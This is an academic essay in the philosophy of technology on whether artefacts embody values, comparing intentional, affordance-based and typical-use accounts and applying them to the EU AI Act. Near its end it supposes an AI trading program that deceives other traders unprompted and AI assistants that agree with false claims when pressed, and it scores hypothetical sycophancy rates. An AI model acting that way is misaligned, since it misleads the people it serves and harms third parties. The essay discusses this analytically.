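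The case for including designers' aims starts from a link between values and reasons. According to Kroes and van de Poel, if something is valuable in some respect, people have reasons to respond to it positively, for example by admiring it or using it. But people can also have such reasons when the thing isn't valuable. Someone who has promised a friend a vase has a reason to protect it from theft, and would have the same reason if the vase were hideous, because the reason comes from the promise. Philosophers call this the problem of the "wrong kind of reasons". To attribute a value to an artefact, we need reasons that originate in the artefact itself.

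Van de Poel, who later extended the account to AI systems, uses this point to distinguish intended, realised and embodied values, which people often confuse. Intended values are the ones designers aim at, and realised values are the ones that come about when people use the artefact. Neither is enough to judge the artefact by, because designers can fail, and a bad outcome may be due to misuse or bad luck. For example, one fatal accident does not show that a self-driving car is unsafe, since the circumstances may have been exceptional. An embodied value is one that the designers intended and that people realise when they use the artefact properly.

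One may object that designers' intentions lie outside the artefact too. A defender can answer that intentions are part of what makes something an artefact; without a purpose, a dike is only a long heap of clay. But this shows only that an artefact needs some purpose, not that every value it embodies has to be among its purposes.

Proper use of an artefact depends on its use plan, the way of using it that its designers communicate to users. Houkes and Vermaas, in *Produced to Use*, argue that artefacts are best characterised by the use plans they are embedded in, not by their functions. The use plan for a kettle is roughly to fill it, switch it on and wait. When a competent user follows the plan in the right setting, the artefact should do what it is for. So a ladder may still embody safety if it slips because someone stood it on ice, but not if it collapses under a careful user on level ground.

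Proper use in this sense may differ a good deal from typical use. Van de Poel also applies his account to social rules, and he accepts that a rule which hardly anyone follows can embody a value that it rarely realises. Suppose a machine is safe if its users follow a forty-page manual, but almost none of them read it. On the intentional account, the machine must still embody safety, and its users fail to realise that value. Brey would look at what normally happens and conclude that the machine tends to injure people. His conclusion seems more useful to someone deciding whether to buy the machine.

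The distinction still helps in deciding what to change. If an artefact embodies the value its designers intended but people do not achieve that value when they use it, changing how they use it may be enough. If the artefact does not embody the value, training users better will not be enough, and the design has to change. If the problem is an effect that nobody foresaw, such as discrimination by an AI system, the designers may have to aim for a further value, in this case fairness.

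### The dike, the knife, the pacemaker and the recommender system

Van de Poel applies the definition to cases including sea dikes, a bread knife and a pacemaker. Sea dikes embody safety because engineers design them to protect people from floods and they do so. A bread knife can kill, but it does not embody a disvalue of killing, because its makers designed it to cut bread and killing is not part of its use plan. The designers of a pacemaker want it to contribute to the patient's well-being, but if they design it badly and it fails to do so, it does not embody that value.

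The remaining case is a recommender system, a program that chooses which articles, videos or products to show each user. Its designers want to serve their customers, but the system regularly helps to create filter bubbles and echo chambers, in which people see mostly what they already agree with. By doing so, it contributes to untruth and a lack of respect, which van de Poel counts as disvalues. On his account, the system does not embody these disvalues, because nobody designed it to promote them.

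Van de Poel admits that this conclusion may look mistaken, because the effect recurs when people use the system as its designers intended. The pacemaker raises a similar difficulty, which he does not discuss. His account implies that a bad pacemaker fails to embody well-being, but not that it embodies any disvalue, even if it injures most of the patients who receive it.

Van de Poel considers removing the reference to intentions but decides against it. He thinks the bread knife would then embody the disvalue of killing. Since people can misuse almost anything, artefacts would embody far too many values.

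Van de Poel is right that an artefact does not embody a value just because one of its possible uses has a certain effect, but it doesn't follow that designers have to intend the effect. On Brey's account, killing is a peripheral use of a bread knife, while showing people things to read or watch is the central use of a recommender system, so one can treat the two cases differently without asking what anyone intended.

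Van de Poel's own solution relies on redesign. He borrows Winner's remark that unintended consequences are usually "not not intended", meaning that nobody aimed at them but nobody took care to prevent them. When an artefact systematically produces a disvalue, at some point it is no longer good enough that nobody intended it. The designers, and to some extent the users, acquire a duty to avoid the disvalue, and so to design for the opposite value. He concludes that it is better to say the recommender system fails to embody certain positive values than to say it embodies disvalues.

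The duty is plausible, but it is too weak to say only that the recommender system fails to embody truth and respect. A bread knife also fails to embody them, and this is not a problem. The recommender system's failure matters because the system does harm, which the description leaves out. The timing is also a problem, because the designers' duty begins only when they learn, or should have learned, that the system feeds echo chambers. If it does so for three years before researchers notice, it affects its users in the same way throughout that time.

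Suppose that the company reads the research and keeps the system as it is, because it makes money. The company foresees the echo chambers but does not aim at them, so strictly speaking the system still embodies no disvalue. A defender of the account could say that knowingly leaving an effect in place counts as designing for it. That amendment is sensible, but it extends the account to what designers accept as well as what they aim at, and it still wouldn't cover the first three years.

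Van de Poel does relax the requirement of intention for large systems of people, rules and machines, which usually grow out of earlier systems and which nobody designs as a whole. He allows such a system to embody a value if it promotes that value because of some components that people designed to promote it. Road traffic in the Netherlands could embody safety partly because lawmakers introduced the rule about driving on the right to make the roads safer. Designers can embed a value in such a system by redesigning a single part, though van de Poel warns that an AI system that adapts as it runs may lose the values its designers gave it.

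### Klenk's objections

Klenk argues that the intentional account makes embodied values very hard to discover. Nobody can perceive an intention, and the designers have usually finished long before anyone evaluates their work. Inferring their intentions from the artefact is risky, because very different aims can lead to the same choice. A designer may have used wood to save money, to buy from a local supplier, to make the product smooth to the touch, to avoid an unhealthy material or to please customers. Design briefs and lists of requirements are better evidence, but only if they survive and outsiders can access them.

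This is a practical difficulty for the account more than a refutation. Historians can establish what people intended, though the dispute about Moses shows how long it can take. We can also infer much more about intent from a combination of features than from a single piece of wood, a possibility Klenk mentions but says nobody has worked out. Designers generally know their own aims, so the account can guide them even when it is of little use to an inspector. The inspector's difficulty is still awkward for van de Poel, who wants to assess whether AI systems comply with published ethical principles, because people outside the company often have to make that assessment.

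Another of Klenk's arguments applies even when the records are perfect. Suppose an inventor makes a prototype and a manufacturer makes exact copies of it with quite different aims, and both write their aims down. On the intentional account, the prototype and the copies could embody different values despite being physically indistinguishable. It is also unclear whose aims should count, since several people may work on one design and disagree about what it is for. Radder (2009) holds that the intentions of policy makers, financiers, manufacturers and users can also help make a technological system functional. His notion of functionality does not presuppose a principled line between "proper" functions, which designers intend, and "improper" ones, which other people intend. If he is right, designers have no special authority over what an artefact is for, and there are even more aims to reconcile.

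A defender of the view that values must be intended can accept that physically identical objects may differ in value. Kroes and van de Poel hold that embodied values are extrinsic, so they can depend on how an object is related to people. Someone's wedding ring, for example, has a value that an identical ring in a shop window lacks. And if an artefact consists of a physical structure together with a use plan, then copies with different use plans are different artefacts, so they can embody different values.

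Safety does not seem to work like the value of a wedding ring, however. Suppose a railway company builds a coastal embankment with the same height and materials as a nearby sea dike. The company only wants to run trains, but its embankment holds back the sea just as well. The villagers behind the two structures are equally safe and have equally good reasons to want them preserved. According to the intentional account, only the dike embodies safety.

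The builders' intentions do make some difference. The people in charge of the dike will inspect and repair it for the villagers' sake, while the railway company may let the embankment crumble when the line closes. So if someone designed a structure for safety, we have reason to expect it to keep protecting people. But the intention is evidence of a lasting tendency that could exist without it.

Appealing to use plans helps with Klenk's worry about hidden intentions, because designers communicate these plans to users. But designers do not announce all their aims. A city does not tell people who sit on a bench that the bars on it are there to stop homeless people from lying down. If only the communicated plan counts, the bench embodies no disvalue, but if private aims count too, outsiders again have to find out what they were.

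Klenk's remaining objection is that embodied values could never change. On the intentional account, an artefact receives its values when people design it, so it can later lose a value by ceasing to contribute to it, but it cannot acquire a new one. Yet people often adopt things for purposes that the designers never considered. Klenk's examples are graffiti, portable cassette players used to listen to religious sermons, and low-rider cars, whose owners change the car's structure along with its use and meaning.

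What people value can change as well. *Value Change and Technological Design* (van der Weij, Steinert and colleagues, 2023) points out that sustainability became a core value in the design of energy technologies only with the energy transition. A windmill built three centuries ago only to grind corn has the sustainability that engineers now try hard to achieve, but on the intentional account it can't embody that value, because its builders didn't aim for it.

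One could respond that an artefact's value need not depend on how anyone uses it. The Mona Lisa would presumably still be beautiful if nobody were left to look at it. Klenk grants that this response is available but thinks it blurs the difference between tools and works of art. People who believe in neutrality insist that a tool's value has something to do with its use, so an account that makes actual use irrelevant is unlikely to persuade them.

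A better answer is that some new uses count as redesign. Theorists of use plans distinguish passive users, who follow the original plan, from idiosyncratic users, who depart from it for their own ends and tell nobody, and innovative users, who develop a new plan and pass it on to others. Van de Poel counts innovative use as a kind of redesign, even when the object stays physically the same. So if some owners of cassette players taught others to use them for sermons, they gave the players a new use plan, and the players may now embody a value that the manufacturer never thought of.

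This answers the claim that embodied values could never change, but it covers only changes that somebody intends and communicates. Suppose thousands of people, without telling anyone, start using baby monitors to eavesdrop on their lodgers. Nobody has passed on a new use plan, so nobody has redesigned the monitors, however common the practice becomes. The answer also doesn't help with the recommender system, because neither its users nor its designers are trying to build echo chambers. Klenk's solution is to drop intentions and look at the actions an artefact makes available to normal users.

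### Features with no other justification

Miller connects an artefact's values to its purpose, but not to what anyone actually intended. His Values-Principle concerns value-laden functions, such as keeping homeless people off a bench. An artefact embodies the corresponding values if it needs certain physical features to perform such a function effectively and there is no other reasonable justification for those features. One can apply this principle by examining the bench and considering what its bars could be for, without finding the designer's notes.

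The principle also makes the Long Island overpasses easier to judge. Joerges explains their height by the style of the parkways. If that is a reasonable justification, the principle gives no grounds for attributing racism to the overpasses, whatever Moses privately thought. The principle also removes much of the problem of identical copies. Two benches with the same bars in the same kind of street have the same available justifications, even if one manufacturer had kinder motives.

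The principle's weak point is the phrase "no other reasonable justification". The bars on a bench may also serve as armrests that help older people stand up. If that is enough justification, a city can escape the principle by finding some small benefit in a feature it wants for another reason. If it isn't, we have to judge how well the innocent explanation fits, for instance by asking whether the bars are at a sensible height for an arm. That seems the right approach, but the answer will often be a matter of degree.

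Miller offers the principle only as a sufficient condition, and he says in a note that it doesn't cover two of his own examples. One is an HP camera that, in a widely watched 2009 video, tracked a white woman's face but not a black man's. The other is early colour film, which could capture many shades of light skin but made darker skin look monotonous. Photo laboratories calibrated the colours with a card showing a white woman. Neither product has a feature whose only justification is to serve black people badly. Miller still thinks such failures may reveal racist assumptions about who the users would be, which the makers unknowingly built into their products.

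Miller accepts that artefacts can embody values that nobody consciously intended, but he has no general test for finding them. His principle works best for uncovering hidden purposes, where it partly answers Klenk's worry about knowledge. It reveals nothing about the recommender system, because ranking articles by what people click on has an obvious commercial justification.

### Harmful functions that nobody intended

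Heyndels allows that an artefact can embody a disvalue through a harmful function that nobody intended. His argument depends on two distinctions between kinds of function.

An aetiological function explains why something exists. Hearts have the function of pumping blood because natural selection favoured animals whose hearts pumped it. Light switches exist because people wanted to turn lights on and off, so their function has a similar explanatory role, although it comes from intentions. A system function, by contrast, is a contribution to what some larger system can do. A car battery contributes to the car's capacity to transport people, and one can say so without knowing anything about the history of batteries. The same function can be of both kinds. Since people may or may not intend a function of either kind, there are four combinations:

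| | Intended | Not intended |
|---|---|---|
| **Aetiological function** | A sea dike protects people from floods | A totem pole strengthens a tribe's sense of identity |
| **System function** | A sea dike works with canals and pumping stations to control floods | A camera that fails to track black faces contributes to racial inequality |

Heyndels first uses history to answer Klenk's objection about change. The designer's intentions explain why an artefact came into existence, but users' intentions may explain why it continues to exist. Most accounts deny that Alfred Nobel meant dynamite for killing people. But people have used it to kill, and if that use helps explain why dynamite still exists, killing is one of its aetiological functions. Heyndels concludes that when most later uses deserve a different moral judgement from the original purpose, the artefact can plausibly come to embody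 a different value. Because this test depends on most later uses, applying it requires some way of counting them.

History can also give an artefact a function that nobody intends or even recognises. The sociologist Robert Merton called these functions "latent". A totem pole may hold a tribe together without its members realising it, and this may be partly why they still have totem poles. Heyndels thinks football shirts can work the same way.

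He explains unintended disvalues through system functions rather than latent functions of this kind. He cites smartphones, offices and cars that are designed for men and harm women. It is enough that these things contribute to a wider pattern of inequality, whether or not the harm explains why anyone makes them. Researchers can establish this contribution by gathering data systematically and considering other explanations. On this view, such products go against the value of fairness, even if their designers had good intentions.

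This makes disvalues easy to attribute, perhaps too easy. Heyndels himself calls the notion of a system function "extremely inclusive". A water bottle contributes to its owner's capacity to stay hydrated, but presumably also to the capacities of her family, her sports club, her employer and the global economy. In the same sense, bread knives contribute to violent crime, so van de Poel's worry about too many values returns. Heyndels discusses only harmful contributions to social inequality, but he gives no reason to exclude other harms. The relevant difference seems to lie in typical use, which the theory of functions does not capture. The camera fails black users when they use it in the ordinary way, whereas people rarely use bread knives for murder.

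Latent functions would provide a stricter test, though Heyndels does not develop one. Suppose that people stay longer on a website when it shows them opinions they share, and that the company keeps whichever ranking method holds their attention longest. No engineer aims at echo chambers, but they help to explain why the company keeps this method, roughly as pumping blood helps to explain why animals have hearts. Echo chambers would then be a function of the recommender system, fixed by its history without anyone intending it. The usefulness of bread knives for murder does not help to explain why people keep making them. This test separates the two cases without reference to intentions, but it does not cover the HP camera, since failing to track black faces presumably did not help to sell it.

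Heyndels also seems not to have made embodied values independent of the designers' state of mind. He traces these values to what people intended or culpably failed to notice, so a harm that nobody could have foreseen would not give the artefact a disvalue. We would also have to know what the camera's makers should have tested before we could judge the camera. It would be simpler to say that the camera has a disvalue because of how it affects its ordinary users, and to ask about testing only when deciding whether to blame the makers.

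## Values as actions an artefact makes available to normal users

Klenk also judges an artefact by its ordinary users, but he asks what it enables them to do. He builds on the idea of an affordance, which the psychologist James Gibson introduced in the 1970s. An affordance is a possibility for action, good or bad, that an animal finds in its surroundings. An apple affords eating, and a fire affords cooking.

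An affordance depends on the user as well as the object. Gibson's best-known example is a seat. People can sit on any surface that is horizontal, flat, extended, rigid and about knee-high, whether it is a stool, a couch or a natural ledge. The colour doesn't matter, but the sitter's size does, because a surface that is knee-high for an adult is too high for a small child. Donald Norman, who brought the term into design, similarly noted that most chairs also afford lifting, but not to someone too weak to lift them.

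On Klenk's definition, an artefact *x* embodies a value if and only if it affords a set of subjects *S* an ability *A* in conditions *C*, and there is reason to respond positively to *A*. If there is reason to respond negatively, *x* embodies a disvalue. Klenk's main example is the AK-47 assault rifle, which gives almost anyone who picks it up the ability to kill easily in a broad range of conditions. People have moral reasons to oppose enabling this, so the rifle embodies a disvalue whatever its designer wanted.

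The definition sensibly implies that the railway embankment that happens to hold back the sea embodies safety, just as the dike does, because both let villagers live safely behind them. Embodied values can also change on this account, because an artefact makes different actions available when its users' abilities or circumstances change. But some apparent changes are discoveries of actions that were already available, as when people realised that baby monitors could be used to eavesdrop on lodgers.

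### From affordances to values

Klenk argues in five steps that artefacts embody values:

1. Artefacts have affordances.
2. Affordances are response-dependent properties.
3. So artefacts have response-dependent properties.
4. Response-dependent properties are values.
5. So artefacts embody values.

Someone might object to the first step by saying that affordances belong to mere physical objects, whereas an artefact also has a function. Klenk answers that an artefact has both a physical structure and a function, so it has the affordance whichever of the two gives rise to the affordance.

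The second step uses the idea of a response-dependent property, which depends partly on the object and partly on its context, including how people would respond to it. Colour is the usual example. On one common definition, a thing is red if it looks red to normal observers in normal conditions. A red shirt in a dark wardrobe is still red, because it would look red to someone who took it out into daylight. Similarly, a chair affords sitting even if nobody ever sits on it. Klenk needs this because if affordances existed only while people were using them, an artefact's value would come from its use, as defenders of neutrality claim.

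The context includes what people know. A postbox affords posting letters only to someone who can tell it from a litter bin. Klenk also mentions Europeans stranded in Greenland who couldn't hunt with the local tools because they had never learned how. He says the tools afforded hunting but the Europeans failed to take up the affordance. But his own definition makes affordances relative to a set of subjects, so it seems better to say that the tools afforded hunting to the people who had learned to use them and not to the Europeans, just as a heavy chair doesn't afford lifting to a weak person.

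The fourth step is false as stated, because being small enough to grasp is a response-dependent property but not a value. Klenk doesn't seem to mean the step literally, since he says elsewhere that he has no theory of what values are and claims only that an artefact's response-dependent properties can be valuable. That claim is more plausible, but the argument then needs a further premise, that some of artefacts' affordances are valuable. Examples such as the rifle and the dike can support this premise.

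It is harder to show that an affordance can be valuable for its own sake. Kroes and van de Poel require this of embodied values, and Brey's tendencies did not seem to meet it. Klenk compares affordances to character traits. Truthfulness is useful, but it also seems good in itself, even in someone who never has occasion to show it. Similarly, he suggests, it may be good in itself that an armchair enables comfort, apart from any comfort people get from it.

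The comparison is doubtful. We may admire a truthful castaway who has nobody to talk to, because truthfulness is part of her character, but an armchair on the same island seems wasted. Klenk could drop the requirement that embodied values be final, but that would weaken his reply to anyone who thinks artefacts are only means.

### Spoons, rifles and bread knives

People can use almost any artefact in a vast number of ways. If every possible use counts, a bread knife embodies killing. Van de Poel kept designers' intentions in his account to avoid this conclusion. Klenk illustrates the problem with a 2008 short film, *The Horribly Slow Murderer with the Extremely Inefficient Weapon*, in which a murder with a spoon takes many years. Spoons therefore make killing possible, but an account of embodied values shouldn't imply that a spoon is as bad as an AK-47.

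Klenk also imagines an AK-47 shot into outer space, where no human will ever use it again. The rifle still affords killing, because a person who had it in the right circumstances could kill with it. Klenk first says that it also keeps whatever disvalue there is in enabling people to kill. He then decides that empty space is not a relevant setting for judging a rifle, so the rifle keeps its affordance but plausibly loses its disvalue. This is close to Miller's conclusion about a gun floating in space.

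Klenk's solution is to grade affordances by what normal users can do in normal contexts. He asks three questions about an ability:

- How many people have the ability, given the artefact?
- How likely are they to succeed in normal circumstances if they try?
- How normal are the circumstances in which this happens?

Whether there is reason to promote or oppose the ability is a separate question. The AK-47 scores high on all three. A spoon scores very low on the second, because hardly anyone who tried to kill with one would succeed. The rifle in space scores low on the third.

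Klenk does not apply these questions to the bread knife, which scores much closer to the rifle than to the spoon. Almost any adult can pick one up, a determined attacker has a fair chance of killing with it, and a kitchen with another person in it is a normal setting. The questions cover how likely people are to succeed if they try to kill, but not how often they try. So Klenk's reply works for the spoon but not for the bread knife, the example that made van de Poel worry about too many values.

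Klenk could add that normal users of bread knives don't want to kill anyone. This would resolve the knife example, but it makes users' aims part of what counts as a normal user. We would then have to ask what people ordinarily use the artefact for, which is nearly the same as asking about Brey's central uses.

A better answer is to ask what an artefact adds to the abilities people already have. Someone in a kitchen could also kill with a heavy pan, so the bread knife adds fairly little, whereas a rifle allows one person to kill dozens from a distance. This explains, without mentioning anyone's aims, why the rifle is worse. But the comparison requires a baseline, as Brey's talk of promoting and harming values did. In a house with no other weapons, even a bread knife might add a lot.

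### Who decides what is normal

Klenk concedes that normality and relevance probably cannot be defined in purely descriptive terms. He thinks people understand both tacitly, relative to their practical interests, and he hopes this understanding will be enough. It is enough for the spoon, because people can see that the film is absurd without a theory of normality.

The admission matters more for the method Klenk recommends to engineers. They should first use social science to measure which actions an artefact makes likely in a given context, and then use ethics to decide whether those actions are desirable. If judgements of normality already depend on people's interests, the measurement is not independent of the evaluation. A gun manufacturer may take the normal setting to be a shooting range, while a surgeon who treats gunshot wounds may take it to be a street at night. Both could measure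 carefully and still reach different conclusions about the same gun.

Considering the practices in which people use an artefact may help identify its normal uses. In a university office, a table normally affords working on a laptop. Fencers may use the same table to stage a match, and their practice has its own standards for doing so. An artefact can therefore have several normal uses without every possible use being normal. But considering practices does not settle which practice to look at when people disagree, as the manufacturer and the surgeon do.

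A 2023 criticism of Klenk's account raises two further problems. The first is that standards of normality vary with time and place, so the values that artefacts embody must vary too. This shouldn't trouble Klenk much, because he wants embodied values to be able to change. The second is that an artefact's most important affordances are sometimes abnormal ones. Very few people can launch a nuclear weapon, and they would do so only in highly abnormal circumstances. The weapon therefore scores lower than a rifle on Klenk's first and third questions, although its power to destroy a city is the most important thing about it.

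Klenk could reply that the reasons to oppose destroying a city are strong enough to make up for the low scores. That seems right, but he gives no method for combining the scores with the strength of the reasons. Without one, we can't tell how rare a terrible use has to be before it stops counting against an artefact.

According to the same criticism, a moral framework, rather than a standard of normality, should determine which affordances are relevant. *Human Flourishing and Technology Affordances* (Ferdman, 2023) evaluates technology using one such framework, perfectionism, the view that people flourish by exercising their human capacities well. This helps fill a gap in Klenk's definition, which doesn't specify what gives us reason to welcome or oppose an ability. But people who reject perfectionism may also reject evaluations based on it, even when they agree about everything the artefact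 enables.

### Effects that nobody asked for

In his three questions, Klenk assumes that a user is trying to do something, though he sometimes uses "affordance" more broadly. In Gibson's sense, a cliff affords falling off, even though people rarely do so on purpose. The formal definition Klenk borrows covers both what people do and what happens to them. But he adds that an affordance makes an outcome more likely provided that the user aims at it. This condition excludes many of the effects that worry critics of technology.

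Suppose one translation program makes letters rude when users ask it to, while another often makes polite letters rude without being asked. Someone who wants a rude letter may find the first more reliable, but the second is worse for ordinary users, who can't avoid the harm simply by not wanting it. We miss this problem if we consider only what users can do when they try.

A defender of the affordance account can cover some of these cases by choosing carefully whose abilities to consider. Spyware gives users no ability they would object to having, but it lets other people collect their data. The HP camera afforded face tracking to the white woman in the video but not to the black man, so its fault is a difference in what users can do. Klenk's definition would need an extra clause for this case, because it mentions only abilities people have, not ones they unfairly lack. The recommender system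 is harder to accommodate, because its users gain the ability to find articles they like, and the echo chamber is a side effect that few of them want.

In *How Artifacts Afford*, Davis shifts the question from what objects afford to how they afford it, for whom and in what circumstances. Klenk's definition includes the last two, as subjects and conditions, but not the "how".

### Tollon on the force of an affordance

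Tollon (2021), in *Artifacts and affordances*, accepts most of Klenk's account but thinks it doesn't explain why an artefact makes some actions more likely than others. He adds two distinctions from the philosopher Roy Dings.

The first distinction is between mere affordances and meaningful ones, which connect with a person's concerns. A glass of water affords drinking to anyone who can drink, but it attracts a thirsty person much more than others. A forest path may be just a way out for one walker and the way home for another. Tollon agrees with Klenk that the affordance itself is objective, since the water remains drinkable whether or not anyone is thirsty.

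The second distinction concerns force, which ranges from "inviting" to "demanding". According to Tollon, an AK-47 and a handgun both afford lethal force, but the AK-47 is more demanding because its makers designed it to be as lethal as possible, whereas a small handgun is arguably only for self-defence. This explanation relies on the designers' intentions, although Tollon shares Klenk's objections to doing so. He could instead compare how quickly and from how far away each gun can kill, but this would show only that killing is easier with an AK-47, not that its owner is more inclined to kill.

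Tollon's pension example supports the idea of force better. He cites a 37% rise in retirement plan participation among eligible private-sector workers after British employers began enrolling workers unless they opted out. Workers could join or stay out under either arrangement, so their abilities hardly changed, but many more saved. An account based only on abilities would leave out this difference. Tollon thinks that considering people's biases can also help explain the influence of recommender systems that suggest harmful content.

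Force can therefore cover effects that nobody requested, but Tollon provides no scale for it. The obvious measure is how often people end up doing something when they use the artefact normally. That would make the affordance account very similar to Brey's account of built-in tendencies, at least for artefacts like the pension scheme.

People may also not use an option that an artefact gives them because it is hidden. Döbler and Bartnik (2022) argued that technology can hide possible actions as well as reveal them. If a program's privacy setting is deeply buried, the manufacturer could truthfully say that the program affords data protection, even though it shares nearly everyone's data.

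Artefacts can also change what people want, which makes it harder to separate requested effects from unrequested ones. Tollon's example is the microwave oven, which made frozen meals for one quick and easy. Tollon thinks people came to value eating alone more as a result. Someone who heats up a single meal has chosen to do so, but the microwave may have helped to create that preference.

The affordance account fits least well when an artefact makes its own choices. *Can Artificial Intelligence Embody Moral Values?* points out that some AI systems select among options and pursue goals without direct human supervision, which bridges and razors cannot do. One of its examples is a trading program that places large orders to mislead other traders and cancels them before they go through. Suppose a firm tells such a program only to make money, and it starts trading this way. We could say that the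 program lets the firm manipulate the market, but that would be equally true if it did so only on command. A regulator would also want to know how often the program deceives other traders without being told to.

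## How to decide which uses are typical

Anyone who wants to know how often a trading program deceives other traders has to decide which of its trades to count. The program may deceive rarely on quiet days and often during a crash, and a laboratory test may produce a rate that no real market would. Brey's account of central uses, Klenk's questions about normal users and Heyndels's appeal to most of an artefact's later uses all depend on some way of making this choice.

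### Four standards and a tracking app

An artefact's typical uses could be the most frequent ones, those in the designers' use plan, those that keep the artefact in production, or those that society accepts. Brey leaves out the use plan and combines the other three. That works for cars, because driving meets all three criteria. Other products have uses that meet some of these criteria but not others.

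Suppose a company sells an app that shows where a phone is, and advertises it for finding lost phones. Parents checking on their teenage children make 85% of the searches, and people who have lost a phone make 10%. Suspicious spouses secretly tracking their partners make 4%, and mountain rescue teams looking for missing walkers make 1%. The suspicious spouses buy the most expensive subscription, and without their money the company would close the app.

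The app's typical use is watching teenagers if we go by frequency, finding lost phones if we go by the use plan, and spying on a partner if we go by what sustains production. Nearly everyone accepts rescue searches and searches for lost phones, but people will disagree about watching teenagers. So the app gravely harms privacy by the production standard, harms it to a debatable extent by the frequency standard, and hardly harms it at all by the other two.

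The use plan is easy to look up, but it is poor evidence of what the app does to people. The company writes the plan and can keep advertising the app as a way to find lost phones, however customers use it. The plan is useful for assigning blame because it shows what the company has promised.

Acceptance has the opposite fault, as the ransomware example showed, because it can exclude the worst thing people regularly do with an artefact. The term is also ambiguous. Van de Poel (2022), in *Understanding value change*, discusses what Cristina Bicchieri calls "pluralistic ignorance", in which people follow a norm they personally dislike because each believes the others approve of it. Her example is female genital cutting in countries such as Sudan and Burkina Faso, where it is widespread although surveys find low support. In Yemen, by contrast, support (41%) was higher than prevalence (22.6%).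 The parents in the example might be in a similar position to people in Sudan and Burkina Faso, each tracking a teenager only because other parents seem to expect it. Their searches would then be accepted in the sense that parents follow the norm, but not in the sense that they personally approve of it.

How common a use is depends on whether we count searches or users. A worried parent may search for a child's phone twenty times a day, while most people lose a phone once a year at most. If we count users, finding lost phones may be the most common use. The type of harm can help us choose what to count. If each search is an intrusion, we should count searches, but if the harm lies in living under surveillance at all, we should count the people being tracked.

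The uses that sustain production matter because a small group of users can keep a product on the market. But outsiders rarely know where a company's money comes from, and a company funded by advertising may not depend on any particular use.

To work out what an artefact tends to do, we should probably start with its most frequent uses, measuring frequency in a unit that fits the harm, and add any use without which people would stop making the artefact. Spying on partners then counts as a central use even if it makes up only 4% of searches. Whether people accept a use should matter only later, when we ask whether the effects are good or bad. Otherwise our moral views affect the verdict twice, once when we choose the uses and again when we judge them.

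### Intended purpose and foreseeable misuse in EU law

The European Union's AI Act uses something close to a use plan. The European Commission's *Article 3* defines a system's "intended purpose" as the use its provider intends, as set out in the instructions, sales material and technical documentation. "Reasonably foreseeable misuse" is use outside that purpose that may result from reasonably foreseeable human behaviour or interaction with other systems. Eduverse's *Subject matter, scope, definitions, AI literacy* reproduces the consolidated law of 27 July 2026, in which both definitions are unchanged.

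Neither definition mentions how common a use is. If the tracking app were an AI system, both the parents' searches and the spying would presumably be foreseeable misuse, although together they make up 89% of its use. "Misuse" here means only a departure from the provider's purpose, so a rescue team's use could also count as misuse. Frequency matters indirectly, because a provider can hardly call a use unforeseeable when most of its customers use the product that way.

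The distinction affects which systems count as "high-risk" and so carry heavier duties. According to WSGR Data Advisor's *Draft Guidelines Clarify Which AI Systems Are High Risk* (2026), the European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) say that foreseeable misuse does not in itself form part of a system's intended purpose. The same article advises providers to word their terms and promotional material carefully so that they don't promote high-risk uses by accident. This is sound legal advice, and it also shows how far a provider can determine a system's classification by its choice of words.

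The draft is stricter about systems that people can use for almost anything. Jones Day's *Draft EU Guidelines Clarify When AI Systems Are High-Risk* (2026) reports that such a system will count as high-risk if high-risk uses are reasonably foreseeable from what it can do, unless the provider excludes them "expressly and consistently". The word "consistently" presumably stops a provider from forbidding a use in the small print while advertising it elsewhere. But a provider that bans a use consistently does not have to answer for every customer who ignores the ban. As the law firm Addleshaw Goddard points out, the guidelines are not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively.

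A customer can also change a system's intended purpose. CEE Legal Matters' *How AI's Intended Purpose Could Define Companies' EU Regulatory Burden* describes a hypothetical case in which Microsoft forbids customers to filter job applications with its assistant, Copilot, but someone at a company starts screening CVs with it anyway. This would count as changing Copilot's intended purpose for that company, and the company might become the provider of a high-risk system without realising it.

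These rules make sense for allocating duties, since a provider needs to know its duties before anyone has used the product. They are less suitable for finding out what an artefact tends to do. The Act's definition of "post-market monitoring" is more relevant for that purpose. It describes providers collecting and reviewing experience of how people use their systems, so that they can correct problems.

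### Why a sense of what is normal is not enough

Klenk hoped that people's tacit understanding of normality would be enough to pick out the relevant uses. Psychologists have found that this understanding partly reflects people's views about what ought to happen. Bear and Knobe (2016), in *Normality*, asked 92 people online about twenty everyday quantities, such as the number of hours of television a person watches in a day. Some participants estimated the average amount, some gave the ideal amount and the rest said what amount was normal. Participants put average television viewing at four hours a day, but the normal amount at about three. For 70% of the quantities, the normal amount lay between the average and the ideal, compared with the third expected by chance.

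The ideal had a fairly small influence. On a logarithmic scale, people's estimates of the average explained 93% of the variation in what they called normal, and adding the ideal raised this to 96%. The experimenters had also picked quantities for which they expected the average and the ideal to differ. So when people call a use normal, they mostly mean how common it is, with some adjustment towards how common they think it should be.

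The direction of that adjustment matters when we judge artefacts. Someone who thinks that spouses shouldn't spy on each other will probably regard spying as less normal than its frequency warrants. If they then judge the app by its "normal" uses, their disapproval of spying will lead them to judge it too kindly.

Vague words for quantities may have the same problem. Bear and Knobe describe an earlier experiment in which participants read that half the children in a fire had died and half had survived. They were more willing to agree that "many" had died than that "many" had survived. Brey's phrase "a wide range of uses" could have a similar effect, with people more willing to call a range "wide" when the effect is bad. In *The Average Isn't Normal*, Knobe (2022) argues that it is surprising that scientists rely so much on plain averages, since people's ordinary idea of what is normal includes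 value judgements. When assessing artefacts, it seems wise to follow the scientists and count the uses before judging them.

### Three ways to score an effect

Brey states his test in words. The version in symbols that follows is a reconstruction, and its purpose is to show which choices the verdict depends on. Divide everything people do with an artefact into uses. Let w(u) be the share of all use that falls under use u, so that the shares add up to 1. Let p(u) be the rate at which some effect occurs in that use. There are then three obvious scores:

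- the lowest rate among the central uses, min p(u), which fits the literal demand that an effect appear in *all* central uses
- the usage-weighted rate, Σw(u)p(u), which says how often the effect occurs in use as a whole
- the highest rate in any use at all, max p(u), which measures worst-case behaviour

Suppose people use three AI assistants, Systems A, B and C, in the same way. The central uses are drafting text (60% of conversations), looking up facts (30%) and talking over personal decisions (9.9%). In the remaining 0.1%, someone deliberately presses the assistant to agree with something false. The effect at issue is sycophancy. System A is sycophantic in 30% of conversations of every kind. System B is sycophantic only when someone presses it, in 95% of those conversations. System C is sycophantic only when someone talks over a personal decision, in 90% of those conversations.

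| System | Lowest rate among central uses | Usage-weighted rate | Highest rate anywhere |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 30% | 30% | 30% |
| B | 0% | 0.095% | 95% |
| C | 0% | 8.91% | 90% |

The usage-weighted rate for C, for example, is 0.099 × 0.9 = 0.0891. In a million conversations, A would be sycophantic 300,000 times, C 89,100 times and B 950 times. Ranking the systems by their highest rate reverses this order, so someone who tested only for the worst behaviour would conclude that A was the best.

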